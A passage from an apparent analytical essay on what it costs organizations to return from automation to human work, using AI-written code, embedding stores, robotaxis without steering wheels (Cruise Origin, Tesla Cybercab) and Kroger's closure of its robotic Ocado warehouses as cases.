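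*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) tracks individual lines of code and reaches a less favorable result. Agent-written lines survived about as often as human-written ones, but within 180 days bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of the agent-written lines, compared with 2.7 percent of the human-written ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) suggests that the choice of agent also matters. It covers 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and from people in the same projects, and tracks the merged ones for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people.

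Researchers may disagree about bug fixes partly because they counted different things. Agents' code could need fewer fixes per file but more per line if its files were shorter. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that such choices determine the outcome of the comparison, and lists studies that tracked code for periods ranging from three days to several months.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran analysis programs on 302,600 AI-written changes and found that 22.7 percent of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version of the code. Most of the problems they found were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong. The 22.7 percent figure alone doesn't show that AI-written code ages worse than human code.

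Teams also choose which tasks to give to agents, so the code may differ because the tasks do. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to avoid this problem by having agents redo work that people did before 2021, but they have no results yet. Developers in all these projects could also use AI whenever they liked, so the repair rates give a rough idea of how much work people would inherit, but not of how long it would take them without AI.

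### Finding people who will work without AI

Taking code back also requires people willing to work on it by hand. The research organization METR (2026) ran short of them while trying to measure how AI tools affect developers' productivity. In early 2025 it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with 57 developers, including ten from the first. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

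More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. In the remaining tasks, AI appeared to save returning developers 18 percent of their time and new ones 4 percent, but neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, since the missing tasks were those where developers expected AI to help most. It is considering other designs, such as shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, or having each developer use AI on either all tasks or none.

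METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some of the reluctance was about money, though METR believes the main cause was higher expectations of AI. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, so a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. They had come to find manual work tedious, and one compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Unlike a voluntary experiment, an employer can order staff to work by hand. But if programmers can easily find jobs that allow AI, the employer may have to pay more to keep them, which would raise h even if they still know how to work without AI.

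### Why a store of embeddings fits only one model

Data can depend on one particular model more strictly than code does. A common example is a store of embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents the meaning of a text. Suppose an insurer wants its AI agent to search ten million passages from old letters about claims:

1. A program cuts the letters into passages.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of, say, 1,000 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
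3. The store keeps each list with a pointer to its passage.
4. When the agent asks about water damage, the same embedding model converts the question into a list, and the store finds the passages whose lists are closest to it.
5. A language model reads those passages and writes an answer.

The insurer can replace the language model without changing the store, because that model reads ordinary text. If it replaces the embedding model, it has to recompute every list of numbers in the store, because each embedding model assigns numbers in its own way. For example, if each list had only two numbers, the old model might put water damage near (1, 0) and theft near (0, 1), while the new model did the reverse. The new model would then turn a question about water damage into (0, 1), and the store would return letters about theft. If the new model's lists have a different length, the store can't compare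 them with the old ones.

This is cheap as long as the insurer has kept the letters. At 500 tokens (words or parts of words) a passage, the letters come to five billion tokens, and at an assumed price of ten cents per million, converting them again costs $500. Testing the new search would probably cost more. If the insurer has thrown the letters away, it has nothing to convert. It also can't search the old lists once the supplier withdraws the old model, because every question has to go through that model first. In Teece's terms, the embeddings are a specialized asset.

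Keeping the source text also lets people do the work without the model, because a clerk can read a letter but not the list of 1,000 numbers that represents it. To find the right letter among millions, the clerk also needs a claim number, a date, a name or a keyword index. An organization used to searching by meaning may stop recording these, and adding them later by hand would take years. It should therefore keep these labels with the documents and occasionally check that people can use them to find things.

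### Open standards and the missing screen

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard that makes agents easier to replace. Under the protocol, a program publishes a list of the actions it offers, what each one does and what information it needs. Any agent that follows the protocol can read the list, request an action in a fixed format and receive the result. A company with four agents and 20 programs might otherwise need 80 separate connections. With the standard it needs 24, one for each agent and each program, and replacing an agent affects only one of them. The instruction file in OpenAI's experiment also makes agents easier to replace, since other companies' coding agents read files named AGENTS.md too.

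Fitting the new agent to the work can still take time, as with the workflows in Maven. Some builders told Lyu and colleagues that their systems got better or worse when a supplier updated its model, even though the builders had changed nothing. Workarounds for the old model's weaknesses could hold the new one back.

Such a standard can also make an organization more dependent on machines in general. An organization that can connect agents easily has more reason to give them work. Each new function then needs an interface for agents, and a screen for people becomes an extra expense. If staff only reach the function by asking an agent, the organization may never build the screen, and its staff will then depend on agents as much as the customers of a "headless" software company do.

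This isn't inevitable, because agents can also use the tools that people use. OpenAI's engineers let Codex control a web browser so that it could open the product, reproduce a fault and check the repair on screen. Codex also used the team's standard development tools. A direct connection is often faster, but an agent that uses the interface built for people every day will run into trouble when that interface breaks, which gives the owner a reason to keep it working.

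### Using AI to make the return cheaper

All these costs may fall as AI improves, since agents could do much of the conversion themselves. They could build the missing screens, split up long functions, explain the code, and add dates and claim numbers to old letters. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) argues that AI makes it cheaper for a firm to produce software that fits only its own needs. If so, such software would also be cheaper to replace, and its owner would have less to lose by abandoning it.

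One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues would stop preserving particular programs. A company would instead keep the specifications, tests and necessary infrastructure, and have AI regenerate the program when it needed a new version. In the researchers' survey of 80 practitioners, 67 percent rated this approach effective, compared with 54 percent for the simpler approach of letting AI maintain code that nobody understands.

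Converting older codebases for agents has limits, even with AI's help. Böckeler doubts that it is always worthwhile, because many of these codebases are too irregular, and the same irregularity would hinder a conversion for people. Klotz writes that agents struggle with old systems whose rules nobody has written down. He also cites the common estimate that 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost comes after its initial development, so making code cheaper to write mostly affects the smaller share of the cost. Both wrote in the first half of 2026, and agents have improved since, so these limits are probably looser now.

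AI can help with the return only if it is still available, which depends on why the organization is going back. If AI has become too expensive for everyday work, the organization can still pay for a few last weeks of use to do the conversion. If one supplier withdraws, another supplier's agent can do the conversion, though the organization could then switch to that supplier instead of going back. But AI can't help during an outage that affects every model, or after a general ban. And an organization that is going back because it no longer trusts what agents write has little reason to rely on them to explain the code.

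Suppose taking over a program costs $2m by hand and $0.5m with an agent's help, and an agent would be available in 70 percent of the cases where the company might have to take it over. The expected cost is then $0.95m. This average is a poor guide to how much money and staff the company should keep in reserve, because in the other 30 percent of cases it needs the full $2m, probably in a hurry.

The company can avoid much of this risk by having agents do the conversion in advance. While the agents are still running the system, they can keep the documentation current, maintain a plain set of screens, and regularly export the records in a human-readable form. OpenAI's documentation agent already does part of this. Someone then has to try a few real tasks without AI, because instructions that one agent wrote and another approved may leave out something a person needs. Even if agents summarized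 a million lines of code in a hundred pages, the new maintainers would still have to study those pages, and much of the code, before they could change it safely.

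## Robotaxis built without a steering wheel

Nobody can drive a car without a steering wheel or pedals, so the car is specific to machine operation from the day it is built. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs its robotaxis (self-driving taxis) with ordinary controls, while Tesla and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox have built vehicles without them. General Motors (GM) had both kinds through its subsidiary Cruise and had to take both off the road in late 2023.

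### Cruise's Bolt and Origin

Cruise's taxis were Chevrolet Bolts, small electric cars that GM also sold to the public, with sensors and computers added. Their planned successor was the Origin, a van with sliding doors, six seats facing each other, and no driver's seat. By November 2023 the company had produced hundreds of Origins, according to the Reuters reporter Shepardson.

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of Cruise's driverless Bolts, which dragged her 20 feet, according to Engadget's *GM shelves the autonomous Cruise Origin shuttle van*. The Bolt had a full set of controls but nobody in the driver's seat. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and Cruise grounded its fleet nationwide.

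Cruise brought its Bolts back in stages in 2024. It first had people drive them without passengers. It then let the cars drive themselves in Dallas, Houston and Phoenix with a safety driver ready to take over, as TechYes reported. This was a limited reversion to human driving, since the drivers were there to test the system and not to run a taxi service. But it required no change to the cars, whereas Cruise would have had to install controls in an Origin first. GM halted production of the Origin in November 2023 and shelved the vehicle indefinitely the following July in favor of a new version of the Bolt.

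GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the main reason for the switch away from the Origin was that "we extinguish the regulatory risk", according to The Star's *GM slams brakes on self-driving vehicle without steering wheel* (2024). In 2022 GM had petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, to let it deploy up to 2,500 Origins a year without human controls. Cruise said in September 2023 that approval was "just days away", but the agency still hadn't acted when GM shelved the Origin ten months later. GM had filed a similar petition in 2018 for a Bolt without a steering wheel, but withdrew it in 2020. By 2024 Barra believed that deploying the Origin would require a change in legislation, according to Mathews's *GM-owned Cruise has lost interest in cars without steering wheels* (2024).

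GM took a $583 million charge for halting Origin production at its Detroit plant. Benzinga's *GM Says Cruise Indefinitely Delayed Cruise Origin* (2024) gives $631 million in non-cash charges, before subtracting the part that fell on Cruise's minority shareholders. The smaller number is probably GM's own share, because it is 92 percent of the larger one and GM owned roughly 90 percent of Cruise. Since the charges were non-cash, GM was probably writing down mostly things it had already bought. The split between vehicles, factory tooling and parts is unclear. Even if Cruise had built 900 Origins, $631 million would come to about $700,000 for each, so production equipment probably accounts for much of the charge.

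This is closer to a measure of how much value the Origin's design and equipment lost when GM abandoned the vehicle than to a reversal cost, since GM was replacing one self-driving vehicle with another. A purpose-built van with a steering wheel would also have lost some of that value if abandoned, but GM might not have had to abandon it, because it would not have needed the exemption. The decision also affected Honda, which had worked on the Origin with GM and Cruise and expected it to debut in Japan in 2026. In September 2024 about 20 Origins were parked on a strip of grass at a GM test site, according to GM Authority's *A Bunch Of Cruise Origin Units Are Stashed Away At Milford Proving* (2024). Cruise had said it would use its stored Origins for engineering work.

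In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis, including those with steering wheels, citing the time and money it would take to expand and the growing competition. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Michigan Public's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*. The Origin charge was about 6 percent of that loss. GM planned to use Cruise's engineers, software and sensor work to improve driver assistance in the cars it sells to the public, but the Origin's body had no use in those cars.

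### Standards written for a driver

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can investigate afterwards. A company whose design can't meet a federal standard has to seek an exemption. Many of the standards date from a time when every car had a driver. The brake standard requires a foot control for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Others require a gear display visible to the driver, windshield wipers and defrosters. However, NHTSA confirmed that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal, according to Cannon (2026), in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*.

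These rules made a general-purpose car less risky to build, however well its software drove. A company that kept the wheel could certify its cars and expand, while one that removed it might wait years for permission. NHTSA began to change this with a crash-protection rule, though it did not change the brake standard. Under the rule, a left front seat without controls counts as a passenger seat and needs the same airbags and belts as the right one (NHTSA, 2022).

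In March 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirements for gear displays, wipers and defrosters in vehicles that have no manual controls. In June it proposed dropping the requirements for hand and foot brake controls as well, while keeping the limits on stopping distance. Once it finishes these changes, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

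Any vehicle with manual controls must still meet every existing requirement, even if it can also drive itself. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) applies this to conversions too. If the proposals become law, they would make cars without manual controls easier to sell but no easier to convert, because a company that later wants to add a steering wheel may also have to add a brake pedal, a gear display and wipers.

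The 2022 rule also provides for controls that fold away. The seat behind them is a driver's seat when they are out and a passenger seat when they are stowed. A company could recover much of the cabin space this way and keep the car drivable, though the car would still have to meet the rules for cars with drivers.

Tesla didn't wait for the new rules before starting commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, with the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a wheel or pedals. It told NHTSA that the car complied with all applicable standards. The day service began, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had reached that conclusion, and how far it depended on deciding that some standards don't apply. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla had deployed a "small number" of the cars, though the agency estimates that the audit concerns about 1,000.

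A week later, the agency sent Tesla 21 requests for information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). The agency asked how a car without a pedal meets the rule on foot brakes, and about mirrors and about turn signals that switch off when the steering wheel turns back. It also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Removing them afterwards could violate a ban on disabling required safety equipment. Tesla replied by the October 30 deadline but marked its entire answer confidential.

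In September, riders found a joystick on the Cybercab's touchscreen that apparently lets Tesla's staff move the car. This may raise another legal question, because federal rules define manual controls as a system that an occupant can use for "real-time, sustained, manual manipulation" of a vehicle's steering or speed. A joystick for moving a car a few yards probably isn't meant for sustained use, but if NHTSA decided otherwise, the Cybercab would have to meet the rules for cars with drivers.

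In August 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles on public roads. Its chief executive, Aicha Evans, had said in 2024 that a vehicle needing "manual interaction" was not a robotaxi, and Mathews reported that Zoox had no traditional cars in its fleet. Waymo has grown using cars that people can also drive. By mid-2026 it had thousands of robotaxis carrying customers in 11 cities, according to Transport Topics. If Waymo lost its permits, it could still hire drivers for the cars or sell them to people who drive.

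### Moving a car that has stopped

Robotaxi companies employ many people to keep their cars running, including contract workers who help stuck vehicles (Fortune, 2024). If the car has ordinary controls and still runs, a trained worker can get in and drive it away. Waymo's cars allow this, and so do the Model Ys that Tesla uses as robotaxis alongside the Cybercab. Other companies keep a driver close by. Volkswagen's MOIA America has safety drivers who take manual control of its vans in an emergency, according to the company's *First Responder Interaction Plan*. Motional has staff either in the front seat of its Hyundai robotaxis or in a car following directly behind (Motional, 2026).

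Zoox vehicles have no driver's seat, so a worker sent to move a stopped one must use remote commands, some other control device, or a truck. The same is true of Tesla's Cybercab. In its published instructions, Tesla tells police officers and firefighters to contact the company first, since its staff may be able to move the car remotely. Tesla can also let an officer move it briefly with controls inside the car, if the officer is in uniform and ready to show a badge to the car's camera. Tesla's own workers seem to use the virtual joystick on the car's screen to reposition cars at charging stations, according to EVwire's *Here is the virtual joystick on Cybercab's screen* (2026).

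If none of this works, people can push the car a short distance, steering it by turning the front tires by hand. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) allows this only while the car's low-voltage system has power. The parking brake comes on if that power fails or if the car rolls faster than 5 miles an hour. To move the Cybercab farther, a tow truck has to carry it with all four wheels off the ground, because rolling wheels can make the motor generate power and overheat.

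A steering wheel helps when the self-driving system stops working in a car that is otherwise sound, but not when the motor has failed or a crash has bent the axle. It helps most when many cars stop at once. Suppose a faulty software update strands 1,000 cars. If a driver needs 15 minutes to reach and move each car, 50 drivers could move them all in five hours. If a tow truck needs an hour per car, 50 trucks would take 20 hours, and few cities have 50 suitable trucks standing idle. The joystick could narrow this gap, but only if it still worked during the failure and Tesla could unlock hundreds of cars quickly.

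### What leaving out the controls saves

NHTSA estimated that leaving out manual steering controls would save an average of $995 per car in 2018 dollars, with a likely range of $636 to $1,350. The figure subtracts the cost of the extra safety equipment for the left front seat. It is a projection for 2050 and assumes that carmakers will then be selling 5.8 million driverless cars a year, so it may not apply to today's small volumes.

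GM's experience at small scale was the opposite. Barra told shareholders that the new Bolt would cost much less per vehicle than the Origin. A Bolt for Cruise could share its design and much of its tooling with cars for the public, whereas the Origin's design and tooling costs were spread over a small number of vehicles. At 2,500 vehicles a year, saving $995 per vehicle on steering parts comes to about $2.5 million a year, which would take more than 200 years to match the $583 million charge. The case for the Origin must therefore have rested on its cabin and on hopes of a much larger fleet.

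The earlier break-even test, which divides the extra cost of a flexible design by what it would save on reversion, also works for a single car. If controls cost $995, they would have to save the owner $4,975 on a car that can no longer drive itself to give the same 20 percent threshold as in that example. NHTSA didn't estimate the actual saving, and there is no established resale market for cars without controls.

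Suppose a used robotaxi would sell for $15,000 with controls and for $3,000 in parts without them. Controls would then save $12,000, so they would be worth fitting if the chance of needing them were above 8 percent. That threshold ranges from 5 to 11 percent across NHTSA's range of costs. If the sale were five years away, a 10 percent discount rate would raise the 8 percent threshold to about 13 percent.

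A new robotaxi company could reasonably put its risk of failure higher than that. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a woman, Ford closed Argo AI in 2022, and GM gave up on Cruise. But a failed company might be able to sell its cars to another robotaxi company, in which case the missing steering wheel would matter much less. A Cybercab would be hard to sell even then, because it depends on Tesla's software and support staff, which makes it specific to Tesla as well as to driverless operation.

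The calculation also leaves out the value of the space the controls take up. When Tesla fits a Cybercab with a steering wheel, nobody can secure a child seat on that side, which is half of the car's seating. If freeing that space earned an extra $2,000 over the car's life, keeping the controls would effectively cost $2,995, and the threshold in the example would rise from 8 to 25 percent. For a company that expects to fill every seat, the lost space could matter far more than the price of the parts.

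Leaving out the steering wheel also prevents passengers from grabbing it. Cybercab passengers can press a stop button to request that the car pull over and to connect with Tesla's support staff, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*. A car with controls could offer much of the same protection if it used steer-by-wire, in which the steering wheel sends electrical signals instead of turning the front wheels through a shaft. The company could then disable the steering wheel until its staff unlocked it.

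Tesla already builds some Cybercabs for testing with a steer-by-wire wheel, electronic pedals, extra cabling, supports for the steering column, and an airbag inside the wheel, so the car's body can accommodate a driver. CarScoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* reports that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said in 2025 that the company would fit a wheel and pedals if it had to. Adding them to a finished car would presumably cost more than installing them at the factory. Tesla could reduce that cost by putting the cabling and supports in every car and leaving out only the wheel, pedals and airbag. This would take up little cabin space and might cost less than installing a full set of controls, though Tesla has published no prices for these parts.

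### Whether the controls make passengers safer

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has argued that "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" in a vehicle that no person will ever drive. The agency reasons that many of the old rules prevent mistakes that only a driver can make. A gear display, for example, stops people from reversing when they mean to go forward. In its cost estimate for the 2022 rule, NHTSA assumed that removing the steering controls has no direct effect on safety. It did not base this assumption on a comparison of crash records.

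The assumption is plausible for a passenger in a moving robotaxi. The passenger may be a child, drunk or asleep, and even a good driver in the back seat can't reach the wheel in time. The controls in the Bolt did not help the woman it dragged. A passenger who grabbed the wheel by mistake could also cause a crash that the software would have avoided.

Manual controls contribute more to safety before and after a trip than during it. According to Tesla's guide, the test cars have them to help test and validate safety systems, and Cruise relied on them when it had to show its cars could be trusted again. After a bad software update, a company whose cars have controls can put safety drivers in them and keep carrying passengers at a higher cost. A company whose cars lack controls has to ground them or let them run without safety drivers. Since grounded cars earn nothing, it has more reason to return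 them to service before it is sure they are safe.

NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirements for manual controls while it is still developing standards for how well an automated system must drive. In the meantime, it can investigate defects and oversee recalls. If the driving software were recalled, Waymo's staff could still drive its cars, but Tesla's Cybercabs would have to stay parked until Tesla fixed the software or installed controls.

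## Kroger's robotic grocery warehouses

Kroger, the largest American supermarket chain, used robots in eight warehouses to fetch groceries for online orders. As with cars built without steering wheels, people couldn't take over from the machinery. Kroger closed three of the warehouses in January 2026. Customers in areas with Kroger shops could still order online, because staff could take the groceries off the shelves.

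### How the robots fetch an order

The warehouses use technology from Ocado, a British company that runs an online supermarket at home and sells its system to other grocers. Ocado keeps the groceries in plastic bins, stacked many bins high inside a metal frame. The stacks stand so close together that there are no aisles. Rails cross the top of the frame in both directions, and robots about the size of a washing machine drive along them. An order goes through five steps:

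1. Software works out which bins hold the products and which robots should fetch them.
2. A robot stops above the right stack, lowers a gripper and lifts the top bin into its body. If the product is in a lower bin, robots first move the ones above it to other stacks.
3. The robot carries the bin to a shaft and lowers it to a picking station.
4. A person or a robotic arm takes out the product and puts it in the customer's bag.
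5. A robot returns the bin to whichever stack the software chooses.

The software also prevents the robots from colliding and tries to keep the bins it will need soon near the top. Ocado's system combines automation, AI and data science, according to Automated Warehouse's *Kroger to pay Ocado $350M to shut down three sites*.

Workers in these warehouses stand at picking stations while robots bring them the groceries. If the robots stopped for good, the staff couldn't fetch the groceries themselves. If each stack held 16 bins and the one they needed was, on average, halfway down, someone standing on the frame would have to lift out seven or eight full bins to reach it. An order for 40 different products would mean moving about 300 bins. The staff would also need the software's record of where each product is, because the bins have no fixed places.

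The building is an ordinary refrigerated warehouse, so the owner could replace the frame with shelves. But the shelves would hold far less. If the frame is six meters high, pickers can reach two meters, and aisles take up half the floor, the shelves would hold a sixth as much as the frame. Adding floors inside the building would recover much of the lost height, but would add to the reversal cost.

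### From a plan for 20 warehouses to five

Kroger and Ocado became partners in 2018 and expected to build 20 warehouses, according to Transport Topics' *Ocado Gets $350 Million From Kroger for Warehouse Closures*. Kroger bet that customers would wait longer for groceries if prices were reasonable. In September 2023 it paused the program to see whether the warehouses already running would meet their targets. It later closed three of them. The newest, in Frederick, Maryland, had opened only in June 2023, Supply Chain Dive reported.

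More than two years passed before Kroger closed any of the large warehouses. In March 2024 it shut three "spokes", small depots that pass on orders from the large warehouses, according to Chain Store Age. But a few months later it announced new Ocado equipment for the main sites, and at the start of 2025 it still planned to open two more. Its chief executive left in March 2025. In September his interim successor, Ron Sargent, announced a review of every site, and on November 18 Kroger said it would close Frederick, Pleasant Prairie in Wisconsin and Groveland in Florida. Under Dixit's model, a long wait like this makes sense when leaving is expensive and demand may still recover, though managers who are slow to admit a mistake would also wait.

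The same system had done well in Britain. Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, told Grocery Dive that the main flaw was putting the warehouses outside cities. Too few people nearby ordered, and the vans had to drive a long way to reach customers, so the orders didn't cover the cost of the machinery. American customers also wanted fast delivery, which companies such as Instacart and DoorDash were offering from shops.

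None of these reasons involves a fault in the robots or their software. Kroger's experience therefore helps measure the cost of returning to human work, but it is little help in explaining why an organization might come to distrust a machine. The return was also easier because the robots still worked. Kroger could choose the closing date, give about two months' notice and move the orders while the warehouses were still running. A company whose software failed overnight would not have had time to do this.

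Kroger kept five warehouses open, in Ohio, Texas, Georgia, Colorado and Michigan, and canceled one planned for Charlotte, North Carolina. Like any organization inside the hysteresis band, Kroger could reasonably cancel the Charlotte warehouse while keeping others it would not build again. Expected demand must also have mattered, because Kroger went ahead with its plans for Phoenix and ordered more capacity for Detroit.

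### What the $2.6 billion consisted of

Kroger first estimated that the change would cost it about $2.6 billion. Kroger's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the securities regulator, gives the final charge as $2,497 million. The charge combines at least two kinds of cost and may leave out a third, but news reports often treated the whole sum as the price of closing three warehouses. Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses*, for example, called it a write-down "because of the closures" and counted the payment to Ocado as part of it.

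| Amount | What it covers | Part of the reversal cost? |
|---|---|---|
| About $2,150m | Value written off at the warehouses, plus other liabilities that Kroger didn't itemize | Mostly not |
| About $350m | Payment to Ocado for ending contracts early | Yes, apart from Charlotte's share |
| Not published | Setting up more picking in stores | Yes |

The write-off is a sunk cost, and closing the warehouses didn't cause it. Kroger tested each automated warehouse separately and found that none would recover its book value, so it wrote them all down, including the five it kept open. GM's charge for the Origin was also mainly a loss of this kind.

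The write-off can make the decision look better afterwards because it reduces depreciation, the part of the purchase price charged against each year's profit. Kroger expected the closures and other changes to its online business to raise operating profit by about $400 million in 2026. It depreciates warehouse equipment over 15 years at most, and $2.15 billion spread over 15 years is about $143 million a year that it no longer has to charge. Some of the written-off property would have lasted longer, and Kroger hasn't published how it calculated the $400 million. But any part of the increase that comes from lower depreciation brings in no cash.

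The payment to Ocado is different because Kroger owed it only if Kroger left. On the day of the announcement, Ocado Group's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025) put the compensation for the three closures at more than $250 million. On December 5, Ocado raised the figure to $350 million to include Charlotte, and described it as "principally in lieu of future capacity fees". Canceling Charlotte therefore seems to have cost Kroger up to $100 million before the warehouse had packed any orders. The equipment Ocado had prepared for Kroger's demand was a dedicated asset in Williamson's terms, and the contract protected Ocado if that demand didn't come.

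Kroger paid Ocado about $50 million a year in fees for the three warehouses. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $250 million today is worth $50 million a year for a little over seven years. If the contracts had longer than that to run, paying to leave was cheaper than paying the fees to the end, even before counting other savings. In the reversion rule, the $250 million is part of S, the reversal cost, and the $50 million is part of a, the yearly cost of staying with the machines. Leaving out the fees would make the exit look more expensive than it was.

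Kroger hasn't published what it spent on picking more orders in its stores. Sargent said the stores could reach new customers and deliver faster "without significant capital investments". Much of the cost, such as pickers' wages and delivery companies' charges, recurs every year, so it belongs to h, the yearly cost of human work.

Severance for the warehouse workers would also count toward the reversal cost, and Kroger may have included it among the liabilities it didn't itemize. It was probably small by comparison, since severance and benefits came to $47 million when Kroger cut nearly 1,000 office jobs in 2025, and warehouse workers normally earn less. Because Kroger needed to spend little on the stores, the reversal cost for the three warehouses was probably around $300 million, or about an eighth of the total charge.

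### The workers, the robots and the buildings

Total Retail's *Kroger to Close 3 Automated Delivery Fulfillment Sites, Losing $2.6B* cites a USA Today report that the closures put more than 1,000 people out of work. The robotic warehouses had employed many people at picking stations, in maintenance and in delivery vans, so the return to human picking began with layoffs. Some of these workers may have found similar work in Kroger's shops, but there they would have to know where products are and what to offer when one has run out, which software handles at a picking station.

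Neither company seems to have said what happened to the robots. Kroger's accounts suggest that it had leased much of the equipment. The value of its assets under finance leases, which resemble buying on credit, fell from about $1.9 billion to $0.9 billion during the year, probably too much for normal depreciation alone to explain. Kroger also recorded $246 million of its payment to Ocado as repayment of debt and lease obligations.

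If the robots went back to Ocado, it could use them or their parts in another customer's warehouse. They run only on Ocado's frames, so nobody else would pay much for them. Ocado's other customers are like the second publisher in the printing example, so the robots lose less value with Ocado than with Kroger.

The buildings should be easier to reuse, though their location could be a problem. A warehouse in the wrong place for grocery deliveries may suit a company that supplies shops or restaurants, but the company would first have to remove the frame. Kroger estimated the value of its property and equipment from the prices of similar assets, and the value of its leases from market rents. It therefore expected to recover some value, but it hasn't published a figure for each site.

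### Shops as a fallback

On January 31, 2026, Kroger had 2,697 supermarkets, and customers could collect online orders at 2,408 of them. Staff in about nine out of ten stores were therefore already picking groceries for online customers, and they had the handheld devices, storage space and practice to do it. They picked from aisles that ordinary shoppers needed anyway, so the stores were general-purpose assets. Kroger had never closed them to make way for the robots, so it didn't have to reopen any.

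Spreading the work over many shops also kept the extra load on each shop small. If a warehouse handles 10,000 orders a week and there are 100 shops in its area, each shop takes on another 100 orders. At 45 minutes an order, that is 75 hours of picking a week, or two full-time employees. The shop could hire them in a few weeks and wouldn't need a new building.

Kroger left much of the driving to other companies. DoorDash drivers have collected orders from its shops since the fall of 2025, and Kroger planned to offer more than 2,600 shops on Uber Eats from early 2026, according to Retail Optimiser's *Kroger reduces number of its Ocado automated fulfilment centres*. It also expanded its work with Instacart. These companies already had drivers and apps, so Kroger avoided another one-off cost. It now pays them for each order and depends on them more than before, though it can make the three compete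 for its business.

The change doesn't seem to have hurt online sales. They rose 16 percent in the year that ended just after the closures. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kroger Q3 2026* (2026) reports that they were also up 16 percent, after adjustments, in the third quarter of 2026. In Kroger's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the new chief executive, Greg Foran, told shareholders that the online business would make a profit in 2026 for the first time.

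It is harder to tell whether picking in stores costs less. Kroger counts delivery from its warehouses as part of its merchandise costs but delivery from stores as a general expense. Moving an order from a warehouse to a store therefore raises the gross margin, even if delivery costs the same. Kroger credited better online profitability for part of the rise in its gross margin in the third quarter of 2026, and this accounting difference may explain some of the rise.

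Maintaining a second way of working is normally expensive because it stands idle most of the time. Kroger's shops cost almost nothing extra as a fallback because they paid for themselves by selling groceries to walk-in customers. An organization that wants similar protection could look for human work that resembles the work it is automating and that it will continue for other reasons. For example, a bank that keeps some branches for customers who prefer them also keeps staff who can check a loan application.

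This protection has limits. Kroger's online sales of more than $16 billion were about 12 percent of its retail sales without fuel. If the share had been half, pickers would have crowded the aisles and emptied shelves before shoppers reached them, and Kroger might already have closed many shops. The warehouses also took money that could have gone to the shops. Sargent said that "we haven't allocated enough capital to growing stores" because so much had gone into projects such as the warehouses. Another decade of such spending might have left Kroger with fewer shops in the right places and made it much more expensive to return to filling orders from them.

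Kroger still planned to test smaller automated systems inside busy stores. If a system in a back room breaks down, staff can still pick orders from the shelves, but a system that takes over part of the sales floor leaves less space for this fallback.

### A grocer without shops

Kroger built the Groveland warehouse to deliver in central Florida, where it had no supermarkets. When the warehouse closed, staff and DoorDash drivers had no Kroger shelves nearby to pick from, so the company left the market. Its payment to Ocado therefore covered only an exit there, while in some other areas it allowed Kroger to return to human work. Kroger reports one sales growth figure that leaves out "fulfillment center exits in markets where Kroger does not operate stores".

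Most of Ocado's customers are in a better position. Aeon in Japan, Coles in Australia, Sobeys in Canada and Morrisons in Britain all run supermarkets. Morrisons said in 2024 that it would use Ocado's warehouses less and pick more orders in its shops. It already used Ocado's software for picking in stores, so it could move work from robots back to people without changing suppliers. A company that uses the same ordering system for both can shift orders between them without rebuilding its website or retraining its staff on a new program, but it becomes more dependent on that one supplier.

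Ocado's British supermarket sells only online. In February 2019 a fire destroyed its robotic warehouse at Andover, in southern England, which accounted for about a tenth of its capacity. Ocado had no shops from which to fill orders, so it had to move them to its other warehouses. This would not work if a fault in shared software stopped all the warehouses.

The cost to an online grocer of replacing all its robots with human pickers would depend heavily on how much warning it got. Suppose it delivers 50,000 orders a week, each with 40 items and worth $120. At 100 items an hour, people would need 20,000 hours a week to pick them, or about 530 full-time jobs. Suppose also that a warehouse with shelves, cold rooms and trained staff costs $150 million and takes a year to set up. If the robots still work during that year, the grocer can keep selling, and the $150 million raises its reversion threshold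 by $15 million a year. If they don't, it also loses a year of sales, or $312 million. At Kroger's gross margin of 23 percent, that is about $71 million of gross profit, and many of its customers would probably not come back.

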